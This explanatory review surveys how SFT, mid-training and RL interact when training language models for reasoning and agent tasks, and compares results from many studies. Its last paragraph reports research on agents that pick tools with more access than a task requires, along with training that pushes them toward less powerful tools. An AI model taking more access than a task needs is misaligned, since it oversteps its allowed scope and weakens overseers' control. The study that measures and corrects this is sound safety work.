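Mid-training data need not come from a stronger model. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write solutions to about 7,100 GSM8K questions. Their prompts described problem-solving methods from the mathematician George Pólya, such as working backward or splitting a problem into simpler ones. For each question and method, they sampled 128 responses and kept only those with the right answer. They then used a separate reward model to pick the response that best followed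 the method.

The study trained the model on up to 64 solutions per question before applying GRPO. This first stage, which the study calls mid-training, is closer to a cold start because the data consist of short question-and-answer pairs. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions, so the study doesn't show what the method would do for a base model.

On average across six mathematics benchmarks, pass@64 changed as follows:

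| Preparation | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.30 | 44.21 |
| 16 solutions per question | 47.67 | 48.09 |
| 64 solutions per question | 48.17 | 47.62 |

The preparation raised pass@64 by 1 to 2 points, but it helped more by preventing most of the loss that RL caused in the unprepared model. RRV and colleagues suspect that 16 solutions worked best because each group contained 16 rollouts, enough to include most of the methods the model had learned.

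They explain the benefit with a calculation about a single update. Suppose the model samples a token with advantage A, and η is the learning rate. If the model already gives that token a probability of 1 − ε, the update changes the probability by about ηAε². If N tokens are equally likely, the change is about

ηA × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N)

When one token has a probability of 99%, this gives 0.0001ηA. With two equally likely tokens, it gives 0.25ηA, 2,500 times as much. RL can therefore change a model more easily at points where the model has learned several ways to continue a solution. But this calculation, like the table version of GRPO, leaves out the shared weights of a real network.

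Variety of solution methods mattered more than the number of questions. With about 7,400 training examples in each case, 16 methods for each of 463 questions led to better results after RL than one solution for each of 7,408 questions, by a relative margin of about 7% on average. Correct answers also mattered. When RRV and colleagues used varied solutions with wrong final answers, the model did worse after RL than one with no preparation. By contrast, wrong solutions had worked as well as correct ones in the number puzzle that Gandhi and colleagues used.

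RRV and colleagues also trained the model on 16 solutions per question from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, instead of its own solutions. QwQ-32B's solutions were less varied, and the model trained on them had a lower pass@64 after RL. Its output was also more repetitive, so the teacher's style may have been a poor match for a 3-billion-parameter student.

### Using RL during mid-training

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, combined imitation with RL on ordinary text. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to insert short "thoughts" into web pages and mathematical documents, then trained Llama-3-8B to predict both the original text and the thoughts. In the RL phase, Llama-3-8B read the beginning of a passage, wrote its own thought and continued the text. The reward was 1 if gpt-oss-120b judged the continuation close enough to the original,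 and 0 otherwise.

Tan and colleagues then applied standard RL on mathematics problems. These are average scores across four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, in per cent:

| Mid-training of Llama-3-8B | Before standard RL | After standard RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary text | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Text with inserted thoughts | 22.2 | 34.8 |
| Text with inserted thoughts, then RL | 33.9 | 38.4 |

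The inserted thoughts accounted for most of the gain over ordinary text. Since a far larger model wrote them, training on them is another form of distillation. RL during mid-training raised the average by 11.7 points at first, but its advantage shrank to 3.6 points after the standard RL stage. Standard RL could apparently have produced much of the same improvement.

Tan and colleagues argue that RL makes better use of scarce training text. Their token counts support this, but RL also requires computation for the model to generate responses and for the judge to grade them. A different split might be better if total computation were compared.

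The same method had a different effect on Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model. Training on text with thoughts lowered its MATH-500 score from 74.9% to 57.3%, and 1,000 steps of RL mid-training brought it back to 74.6%. Its GPQA score rose from 38.8% to 42.5% across both stages. Imitation can evidently disrupt useful behavior in a model that already reasons well, as it may have done for Nemotron-H.

*Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter reward. The model reasoned about selected next tokens and earned a point only when it predicted the token exactly. It also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning near a target length. It trained on the remaining tokens with ordinary next-token prediction. After later RL on mathematics, Qwen3-14B scored 64.3% with this preparation and 54.2% without it.

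That result is weak evidence about base models, because both models Tian and colleagues tested could already write chains of thought. The preparation also taught them to reason more briefly, and the later RL stage limited responses to 4,096 tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from the models finishing more answers within the limit.

### Adding reasoning data from the start

A developer might also add reasoning data before mid-training. Akter and colleagues tested this by pre-training 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens. The baseline's training text had no dedicated reasoning data, while reasoning examples made up 20% of the text for the other models. After the same SFT and RL, the model with the broadest reasoning mix averaged 56.7% across eight benchmarks, compared with 37.9% for the baseline.

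Akter and colleagues then doubled the baseline's SFT data to see whether it could catch up. Its average after SFT rose from 26.6% to 34.0%, still below the 37.3% of the weakest model pre-trained with reasoning data. They conclude that later training can't fully replace early exposure to such data.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate timing, because the amount of reasoning data also differed. The reasoning models saw about 200 billion tokens of it during pre-training, far more than a doubled SFT set of a few million examples is likely to contain. The study also had no model that received the same 200 billion tokens in a separate mid-training stage, so it can't show whether starting earlier would improve on OctoThinker's approach.

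It does give another example of a benefit that appeared late. Adding a small set of high-quality reasoning examples to a large, varied set did not change the average score after pre-training, but after SFT, the model trained with the added examples scored 4.3 points higher. SFT used the same high-quality examples, so familiarity with them may explain part of the gain.

### Mid-training for software agents

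A software agent reads files, runs commands, edits code and responds to errors over many steps. Ordinary pre-training text rarely records this whole process. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) argues that developers should teach these behaviours during mid-training, so that SFT and RL start from a model already trained on them.

Singhal and colleagues tested a similar approach on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Most of their data came from real software projects, including whole code repositories and records of proposed changes, and about 10% was agent records. They trained the smaller model on 500 billion tokens in sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, long enough to hold most of these documents. After the same SFT, the smaller model scored 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified with mid-training and 60.7% without it. On a multilingual version, mid-training raised the score from 55.8% to 62.8%.

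The agent records made a large difference for their size. In a shorter experiment, mid-training raised the SWE-bench Verified score after SFT by 3.8 points with them and 0.8 points without them. Tests before SFT were again an unreliable guide to choosing data. For example, the model improved greatly at reconstructing files from their edit histories, but such scores did not track results after SFT closely enough.

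The benefit also depended on the software that connects the model to its tools. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on the released models, found that mid-training made little difference to the larger model's performance under OpenHands, the company's standard test software. Singhal and colleagues measured an average gain of 8.6 points for this model on SWE-bench Verified with five other programs. Mid-training seems to have made the model less dependent on one familiar set of tools.

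Developers disagree about whether the model should learn to predict what its tools return. Singhal and colleagues found that including tool output in the loss lowered the SWE-bench Verified score after SFT from 37.8% to 27.5%. *SWE-Universe* (2026) trained on every token of its agent records and still reported improving scores as mid-training continued. It had no comparison run that left out the tool output, so its results can't show whether training on that output helped.

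Mid-training can also protect abilities that later training would damage. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) removed whole functions from programs and trained models to fill them in, with an explanation of the reasoning. In the 14-billion-parameter model, agent training alone sharply reduced some scores on other tasks. Adding the fill-in stage beforehand raised the LiveCodeBench score by 11.1 points compared with agent training alone.

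Most of these agent studies measure results after SFT, so they provide only indirect evidence about RL. Singhal and colleagues struggled to get clear RL gains on their smaller model, found RL too expensive on the larger one, and reported just one short run. They cite Cursor's coding model Composer 2 as a case where further pre-training on code improved later RL with verifiable rewards.

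## What makes cold-start data a good or a bad start?

Cold starts differ in how many examples they use, how often the model sees each one, how long and difficult the examples are, and who wrote them. Developers usually make these choices by testing the model right after SFT and keeping the version with the highest score. In OctoThinker, choosing mid-training data this way would have discarded the version that did best after RL, and the method can fail for SFT too.

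### How well do SFT scores predict the result of RL?

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with SFT followed by GRPO, using more than a million GPU-hours. They started from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, and took their SFT examples from stronger reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. For each version of the SFT stage, they ran RL at least four times, tested several checkpoints and reported the best average pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks.

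In the Llama experiments, models with higher scores after SFT tended to score higher after RL, but SFT scores explained only 43% of the variation in RL scores (R² = 0.43). That figure is rough. When Kang and colleagues fitted the relationship on some of the models and used it to predict the others, R² averaged 0.57 with a standard error of 0.29.

The Llama and Mistral models had already learned to follow instructions, so only the Qwen3 experiments apply SFT to a base model.

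### When a higher SFT score led to a worse result

Repeating the same examples was one way to get a misleadingly high SFT score. Mistral's score after SFT kept rising for up to four epochs (passes through the data), but its score after RL stopped improving beyond two. Compared with two epochs, eight gave a higher score after SFT but a visibly lower one after RL. In one Llama comparison on MATH-500, using varied, unrepeated examples instead of repeated ones lowered the score after SFT by 5 points but raised the score after RL by about 6.

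Some repetition still helped. With the same SFT budget, two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

Training only on the shortest examples raised the SFT score faster than training on a random sample, but led to a much lower score after RL. Kang and colleagues suggest that short examples resemble what the model already writes, which makes them easy to learn but less useful as preparation for RL.

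The length limit may have exaggerated the early advantage of short examples. Kang and colleagues capped responses at about 8,000 tokens throughout, so a model that had learned to write at length would sometimes reach the limit before finishing. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Nvidia study that produced the SFT data for the Mistral and Qwen3 experiments, found that about 30% of its model's outputs exceeded a similar limit when RL began. RL can recover some of the points lost this way by teaching the model to be briefer. But the limit applied to every model, so it can't explain why the models trained on short examples finished with lower scores.

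*Behavior Injection* (Cen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) added behaviours to the SFT data to make a model respond better to RL. Kang and colleagues cite it as a case where examples designed to encourage exploration lowered the SFT score but improved the final result.

### Why Mistral and Qwen3 responded differently

When Kang and colleagues trained Mistral on more SFT examples, its scores rose both before and after RL. Qwen3's score before RL also rose substantially, but its score after RL stayed about the same. When they trained Qwen3 on the same examples for more epochs, its score after RL fell, even though SFT had left it far ahead of the base model.

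Two datasets did improve Qwen3's final score. One contained only the longest examples. The other combined the 10,000 longest with the 10,000 shortest and gave the best Qwen3 result in the study. A possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that Qwen3's earlier training already included plenty of worked reasoning, so ordinary examples added little and could disrupt habits that RL would otherwise have used.

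### How imitation can leave RL less to work with

SFT raises the probability of the exact tokens in the examples, which lowers the probability of other continuations. A model that used several approaches to a problem before SFT may nearly always use one afterward. This raises pass@1 if the approach works, but if it doesn't, every rollout may fail, leaving no learning signal for GRPO.

Suppose two hypothetical checkpoints are tested on the same 100 problems. The narrow checkpoint solves 50 of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the rest. The broad checkpoint solves those 50 on only 60% of attempts, but it also solves 40 others on 10% of attempts.

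| | Narrow checkpoint | Broad checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 45% | 34% |
| pass@64 | 50% | 90% |
| Expected mixed groups, with 16 rollouts per problem | 41 | 83 |
| pass@1 if RL raises every solvable problem to 95% | 47.5% | 85.5% |

A developer using only pass@1 would choose the narrow checkpoint, although the broad one gives GRPO about twice as many useful groups. The last row doesn't account for learning that carries over between problems, which might help the narrow checkpoint solve a few of the 50 problems it is missing.

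### Two better predictors

Kang and colleagues tested two alternatives to pass@1. One was pass@64, which they estimated from 256 answers per problem. The other was the model's loss on reasoning examples held out from the SFT data.

During long SFT runs, this loss eventually rose even while accuracy was still improving. To see how this can happen, suppose half of the held-out solutions to the baker's problem begin with "First" and half with "Seven". A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on the first word. If further training changes the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02, the average loss rises to 1.97. Accuracy stays the same if both openings lead to the right answer, but the model has almost stopped using one of them.

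The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the SFT models matched their ranking by score after RL. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

| Model | What varied in SFT | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Number of examples and epochs | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Number of examples and epochs | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
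| Llama3-8B | Choice of examples | 0.69 | not used | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Choice of examples | 0.70 | not used | 0.98 |

Each dataset has its own style, and a model's loss depends partly on how familiar that style is, so Kang and colleagues did not use the loss to compare choices of examples. Pass@64 doesn't have this problem, but sampling so many long answers takes a lot of compute.

The measures were less reliable for predicting the final score itself. When the number of examples and epochs varied for Mistral, R² was 0.29 for pass@1, 0.57 for pass@64 and 0.79 for the loss, all with large standard errors. To predict this score, a developer must also first run RL on a few of the SFT models to learn how the measure relates to it.

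Although the study trained hundreds of models, each row of the table covers only 10 to 17 SFT models. Kang and colleagues also left Qwen3 out of these tests because its final scores hardly varied. The predictors therefore have no quantitative support on Qwen3, which was the only base model in the study and the model whose SFT scores were most misleading. All the tests used mathematics problems and GRPO.

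### How long should SFT last?

A survey by Yu and colleagues reports that early SFT checkpoints can make better starting points for RL, and cites two studies. One of them, *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, found that the checkpoint with the highest score often does not gain the most from RL. It attributes this to the model drifting too far from the base model's distribution.

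*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) divides SFT into four periods according to the loss on held-out examples: underfitting, stable, mild overfitting and severe overfitting. It recommends switching to RL in the stable period, so RL can start too early as well as too late. On one dataset of easy problems, the best time to switch came later, during mild overfitting.

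*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found no harm from much heavier overfitting. It tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills that it learned separately during SFT. After 1,000 steps of SFT, the training loss was 0.44 and the model was not ready for RL. After 2,000 steps, the loss was 0.16 and RL worked far better. After 4,000 steps, the loss was 0.0004 and the model had almost memorised the examples, but RL worked about as well as it did after 2,000 steps.

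The studies agree more about the risk of stopping SFT too early than about that of continuing too long. The low training loss in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* shows that memorising the examples does not always prevent RL from finding something new. The effect of memorising may depend on whether the later RL problems require alternatives that SFT has suppressed.

### Does a larger SFT dataset still help after RL?

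Liu, Yang and colleagues concluded that a stronger SFT model leads to a better model after RL, provided the RL settings suit it. This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of mathematics and programming problems with responses from DeepSeek-R1. The datasets ranged from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples.

The first four datasets added new problems with one response each, and the later ones also added more responses per problem. Both changes raised the SFT score. Liu, Yang and colleagues estimated that adding problems had the larger effect, with a coefficient of 4.8 compared with 2.6 for adding responses, on a common scale. This comparison is rough because they fitted three parameters to only seven datasets. More responses clearly helped between the last two datasets, which contained similar problems. The last had nearly twice as many responses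 per problem, and AIME 2025 accuracy rose from 41.3% to 49.3%.

They then applied the same RL on mathematics problems to the models trained on the fifth and seventh datasets. The gap between them on AIME 2024 shrank from 6.6 points to 1.6. Sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for each score and about 1 point for the difference between two scores, so some of the remaining gap could be chance.

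The two studies are easier to reconcile because they raised SFT scores in different ways. Kang and colleagues found that the scores were misleading when they repeated examples or chose the shortest ones. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* added new problems and new solutions, which gives the model more variety. Its SFT scores also improved until the fifth epoch, but it did not compare RL runs started from different epochs, so this doesn't show that five epochs of SFT are good preparation for RL.

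The AceReason experiments also showed that the best RL settings depend on the starting checkpoint. Sampling temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens, so a higher temperature produces more varied responses. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained one checkpoint at three temperatures during the second stage of RL. It reached 64.6% on AIME 2024 at a temperature of 0.6, 67.6% at 0.85 and 65.3% at 1.0. They recommend choosing a temperature that keeps the entropy of the model's token probabilities around 0.3. Kang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for every checkpoint, so some checkpoints that gained little from RL might have gained more at another temperature.

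### Fine-tuning that stays close to the original model

A developer can also limit the damage from SFT by changing the loss function. For a target token with probability *p*, standard SFT pushes up the model's raw score for that token in proportion to 1 − *p*. A token at 1% gets a push of 0.99 and a token at 90% gets 0.1, so the least likely tokens change the model most. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* found that these tokens cause most of the forgetting of earlier knowledge. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an example can also contain correct steps that the model would rarely take by itself, so giving those steps the same weight as the others may not help it during RL.

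*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of unlikely tokens by using a frozen copy of the model from before SFT. One version, PriFT-prob, multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the frozen copy gives it. At the start of training, the push on a token with probability *p* becomes *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.01 at 1%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%.

A second version, PriFT-mass, either keeps a token or ignores it. It adds up the probabilities of the target token and every token that is no more likely, and keeps the target if the total is at least 0.5. Suppose that after "Seven trays of 12 make" the frozen copy gives "84" a probability of 0.4, "7" a probability of 0.3, "a" a probability of 0.2 and one other token 0.1. The total is 1 if the example continues with "84" and 0.6 if it continues with "7", so PriFT-mass keeps the token in both cases. If the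 example continues with "a", the total is 0.3 and the token has no effect on training.

An earlier method, DFT, calculates weights the same way as PriFT-prob but uses the model being trained. Tokens to which the model already gives high probability get larger weights, which makes them more probable and increases their weights again. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, taking the weights from the frozen copy instead raised average pass@16 after SFT from 53.9% to 68.6%.

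Wang, Salzmann and colleagues then applied the same RL to models prepared with each method. The table shows the average scores, in per cent, for Qwen3-8B-Base on five mathematics benchmarks.

| SFT method | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@16 before RL | pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 23.2 | 42.7 | 55.0 | 70.2 |
| DFT | 36.4 | 39.6 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 70.2 |
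| PriFT-mass | 39.2 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 67.6 |

DFT was 13 points ahead of standard SFT before RL and 3 points behind afterwards. Kang and colleagues describe this kind of reversal, but pass@16 would not have predicted it, because DFT was slightly ahead on that measure too. A larger *k* might have been a better predictor, because in tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT's pass@k levelled off sooner than that of the other methods. The reversal did not occur on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where DFT was 3 points ahead of standard SFT after RL.

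PriFT-mass had the highest pass@1 both before and after RL, so a high SFT score is not in itself a bad sign. However, standard SFT was a weak baseline because it lowered both the base model's pass@1 (29.9%) and its pass@16 (66.4%). PriFT's advantage might be smaller with examples that suited the model better. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues note that the approach may need more work for tasks the original model knows little about, where an unlikely token may be what the model needs to learn.

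*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) limits how far SFT can move the model. Models trained this way kept higher entropy. They improved more slowly at the start of RL but eventually overtook models prepared with standard SFT, so a developer who compared the two methods after a short RL run could pick the worse one. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) proposes repairing an over-trained checkpoint by resetting the neurons most responsible for its overconfident predictions.

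### Training on ten corrupted examples

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, tested how much the content of the examples matters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only 10 examples for 20 epochs and corrupted them in several ways. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| SFT examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
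| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Solutions with the steps disrupted | 52.4 |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 |
| Final answers without solutions | 8.3 |

Ten examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from learning to write solutions step by step. The collapse in performance after training on answers alone supports this. Content still had some effect, since training on correct solutions led to a score 12 points higher than training on garbled ones.

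A better prompt might account for about half of the MATH-500 gain from SFT on correct solutions. Yang and colleagues measured 54.2% before SFT and 81.2% after, but the same base model had scored 69.0% in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

The result did not carry over well to other model families. Ten correct examples raised Llama 3.1 8B from 3.6% to 11.2% on a slightly larger set of benchmarks, but barely changed the scores of DeepSeek-Math 7B or Mistral 7B. Yang and colleagues did not apply RL afterwards. Studies that did apply it have conflicting results, with wrong solutions working well as preparation for the Countdown number puzzle but not for school mathematics.

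### The choice of teacher, length and difficulty

For these tiny datasets, Yang and colleagues got better results with solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model from the student's family, than with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger teacher. They suggest that R1's long solutions are hard to imitate from so few examples. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, the same base model learned well from R1 when it had far more examples, so the best teacher may depend on the size of the dataset.

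The style of reasoning in the data also matters. The survey by Yu and colleagues cites a study in which teacher models that reasoned directly towards an answer could be more effective than those that explored many branches. Other studies in the survey found that weak student models have difficulty learning from long chains of thought, and learn better when the data include shorter ones or solutions from smaller teachers.

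The effects of solution length and problem difficulty are harder to separate, because long solutions tend to come from hard problems. Yu and colleagues report that several successful datasets used fewer than 1,000 examples, chosen to be difficult and varied. One study found that length mattered more than difficulty. Another found that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length, which is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. Liu, Yang and colleagues used response length as a guide to difficulty when they selected their data. Kang and colleagues trained models on only the shortest examples from that collection, so they were probably also selecting the easiest problems.

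## When is it better to skip the supervised stage?

The studies of cold-start data mostly examined how to do SFT well, but a developer can also skip it. DeepSeek reported no controlled test of skipping SFT for R1, but several later studies compared copies of the same model trained with the same RL, with and without SFT beforehand. SFT raised the final score by 7 points in one case and lowered it by almost 7 in another.

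### RL on half-trained models

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison at many checkpoints of a single 1-billion-parameter model, which they pre-trained on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics. From each checkpoint they trained one copy with GRPO, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by GRPO on the same questions. The questions came from OpenMathInstruct, a collection modelled partly on GSM8K and partly on the harder MATH dataset. It has about 23 correct solutions per question, but SFT normally used one, chosen at random, because developers rarely have more.

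On the GSM8K-style problems, RL raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% for a checkpoint with only 4 billion tokens of pre-training. From 10 billion tokens on, direct RL matched SFT followed by RL and beat SFT alone. Bansal and colleagues tested the checkpoints before RL with eight worked examples in the prompt, the best-scoring setting they tried, so a poor prompt can't explain the gains from RL.

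The earliest successes, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, depended partly on the random seed. RL failed with some seeds, and the main results show the ones that worked. In one failed run at 4 billion tokens, the validation reward reached only 10%, all of it from a small bonus for correct formatting.

Direct RL's good results also depended on SFT having few solutions to train on. When SFT used all of the roughly 23 solutions per question, SFT followed by RL had the highest pass@1, and SFT alone had the highest pass@8 and pass@32.

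On MATH, direct RL trailed SFT followed by RL throughout pre-training. A 4-billion-parameter model started from higher scores but gained no more from RL than the smaller one, and the gap remained. Adding another 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pre-training narrowed the gap. More than a billion of those tokens were worked solutions to MATH-style problems, the kind of text SFT would have provided. Like Olmo 3, this model skipped SFT but had still been prepared for RL.

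Taking more samples per question did not make up for a weak starting model. In a side experiment, Bansal and colleagues picked GSM8K-style questions that a model had solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. Groups of 5 and 64 rollouts led to similar final scores, but the groups of 5 needed less computation.

### Why direct RL raised pass@32

Running SFT first also changed what RL improved. On GSM8K, SFT raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The RL that followed raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32 (sharpening), while direct RL from the same starting checkpoint raised both (expansion). Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL could only refine what it had learned, whereas in direct RL the model had to find its own solutions.

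The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis. They also conclude that SFT limits exploration, which goes further than their GSM8K results allow. From 10 billion tokens on, the two routes ended with about the same pass@32, so the copy that skipped SFT could not solve a wider range of problems. On the other route, SFT had already produced the rise before RL began, and RL had little left to add. The broader dispute over sharpening also concerns values of *k* well above 32.

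The SFT stage may also have been a little too long. It ran for five passes through the data, and in experiments by Kang and colleagues, one model's score after RL stopped improving when SFT went beyond two passes.

Tests outside mathematics give a stronger reason to skip SFT. On six general benchmarks, SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while direct RL left it almost unchanged.

Bansal and colleagues then combined the two methods. At each step they calculated one update from RL and one from SFT, both starting from the same weights, and applied the average. Each method kept its own optimizer state so that the large difference in gradient size would not cause interference. The combined method had the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint of any recipe that used one solution per question, and it preserved the model's general abilities. The abstract describes it as the best "across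 metrics", but its pass@1 was lower than that of direct RL or SFT.

### When the examples are worse than none

In *VideoAuto-R1*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about videos. They skipped SFT because an early experiment with it had gone badly. That experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and an existing set of reasoning examples, Video-R1-CoT. The table shows percentage accuracy on three video benchmarks.

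| Training | VideoMME | MVBench | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| RL | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |

RL recovered little of the performance lost during SFT. On all three benchmarks, the model trained with both SFT and RL scored lower than the model trained with neither.

Liu and colleagues blame the low quality of the reasoning examples. The task probably also contributed. Many questions about videos depend on seeing the right detail, and existing video models often score no better when they reason at length than when they answer immediately. Examples of long reasoning would then teach the model to do something that rarely helps. The experiment tested only one set of examples, so better ones might have worked.

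The starting model had also been through instruction tuning, so the experiment skipped only SFT on reasoning. The instruction tuning probably made it easier to do without a cold start. Liu and colleagues wanted each response to contain a first answer, then reasoning, then a reviewed answer, and they used a detailed prompt and a format reward to get this format. A base model might not have followed the prompt often enough.

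They suspect that skipping SFT had one drawback. When the task was to find when an event occurs in a video, the reviewed answer scored the same as the first one. They suggest this may be because the model wasn't trained on examples of how to reason about that task.

### Stronger models gain less from SFT

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reported more favorable results for SFT. They trained four of Alibaba's vision-language models on problems that combine pictures and text. Their SFT set had about 50,000 examples with reasoning written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the 32-billion-parameter version of the same model, and the RL problems came from the same sources. For RL, they used both GRPO and DAPO, a variant that drops the KL penalty and discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. The scores are averages over four visual mathematics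 benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

Direct RL barely improved the weakest model. With DAPO, the benefit of SFT shrank from 7 points for that model to nothing for the strongest, but with GRPO, SFT still added a point for the strongest. Yu and colleagues explain the trend by arguing that SFT increases the supply of mixed groups most for a weak model.

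The choice of teachers could also explain the results. The strongest student, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was also one of the two teachers, so it had less to learn from the examples than the 2-billion-parameter model. A much better teacher might have helped the strongest student too. The models that went through both stages also received more training in total.

The same starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lost up to 7 points from SFT in *VideoAuto-R1* but almost nothing here. The two studies used different tasks and different examples, and the examples here came from the student's own model family. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues found that examples from Qwen models harmed other visual abilities less than examples from a mixture of outside sources.

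In the same study, SFT on 2,000 examples worked about as well as GRPO on 20,000. This is consistent with the finding that direct RL does well when solutions are scarce, because a shortage of solutions differs from a shortage of questions. RL can generate more solutions when each question comes with only one, but it has little to train on when there are few questions, whereas every SFT example still supplies a complete chain of thought.

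### Why agents usually need a cold start

A base model can write its solution to a math problem in almost any style as long as it marks the final answer. An agent, however, has to call tools in an exact format, often many times, and one malformed call can ruin the attempt.

Suppose the baker's figures are in a shop database and the model must fetch them. It formats each call correctly 30% of the time and reasons correctly 80% of the time. A task with one call then succeeds in 24% of attempts, but a task with five calls succeeds in only 0.8 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Now suppose that a short SFT stage raises the rate of valid calls to 95% and changes nothing else. If the errors are independent, the results with groups of eight rollouts are:

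| Calls needed | Success, 30% valid calls | Mixed group | Success, 95% valid calls | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 89% | 76% | 89% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 62% | 98% |
| 15 | 1 in 87 million | 1 in 11 million | 37% | 97% |

SFT doesn't change how many groups are mixed on the one-call task, but RL could hardly begin without it on the fifteen-call task. The true odds are better than these because errors are not independent, since a model that gets the first call right can copy its format in later calls. A developer can also improve the odds by rewarding valid calls separately or by starting with shorter tasks.

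Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided their tasks in much this way in *ACLArena*. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, they used RL alone for mathematics and instruction following, because the base model could already attempt both. RL on mathematics raised its 2026 AIME score from 6.5% to 25.8%, and RL on instruction following raised a separate copy's IF-Eval score from 46.0% to 86.2%. They used SFT on successful runs, then RL, for searching Wikipedia and for customer service in a simulated shop with up to 15 tools.

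Wang and colleagues also tried RL without SFT on the search task. The share of correctly formatted responses fell during training, and more and more responses hit the length limit. They conclude that the model lacked the basic behaviour that RL needs.

But a shortage of successes may not be the whole reason. The base model already answered 13.3% of the questions in Natural Questions, the search benchmark. If every training question had that success rate, about two-thirds of groups of eight answers would contain both correct and incorrect ones. RL therefore probably had some correct answers to reward, but training still became unstable. A shortage of successes is a more convincing explanation in the shop, where the base model succeeded only 3.5% of the time.

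The *ACLArena* results also weaken the claim that RL doesn't affect other abilities. The copy whose RL covered only instruction following fell from 6.5% to 0 on the AIME. SFT typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as RL did, but a developer who skips SFT still needs to check how RL has affected the model's other skills.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme failure. It studies agents that choose tools with more access than a task requires, and tries to train models to prefer less powerful ones. When the researchers applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the reward fell to almost zero and stayed there. After SFT on 1,994 example runs, GRPO instead raised the reward close to its maximum. The RL tasks did not overlap with the SFT tasks, so the examples must have taught the model something general.

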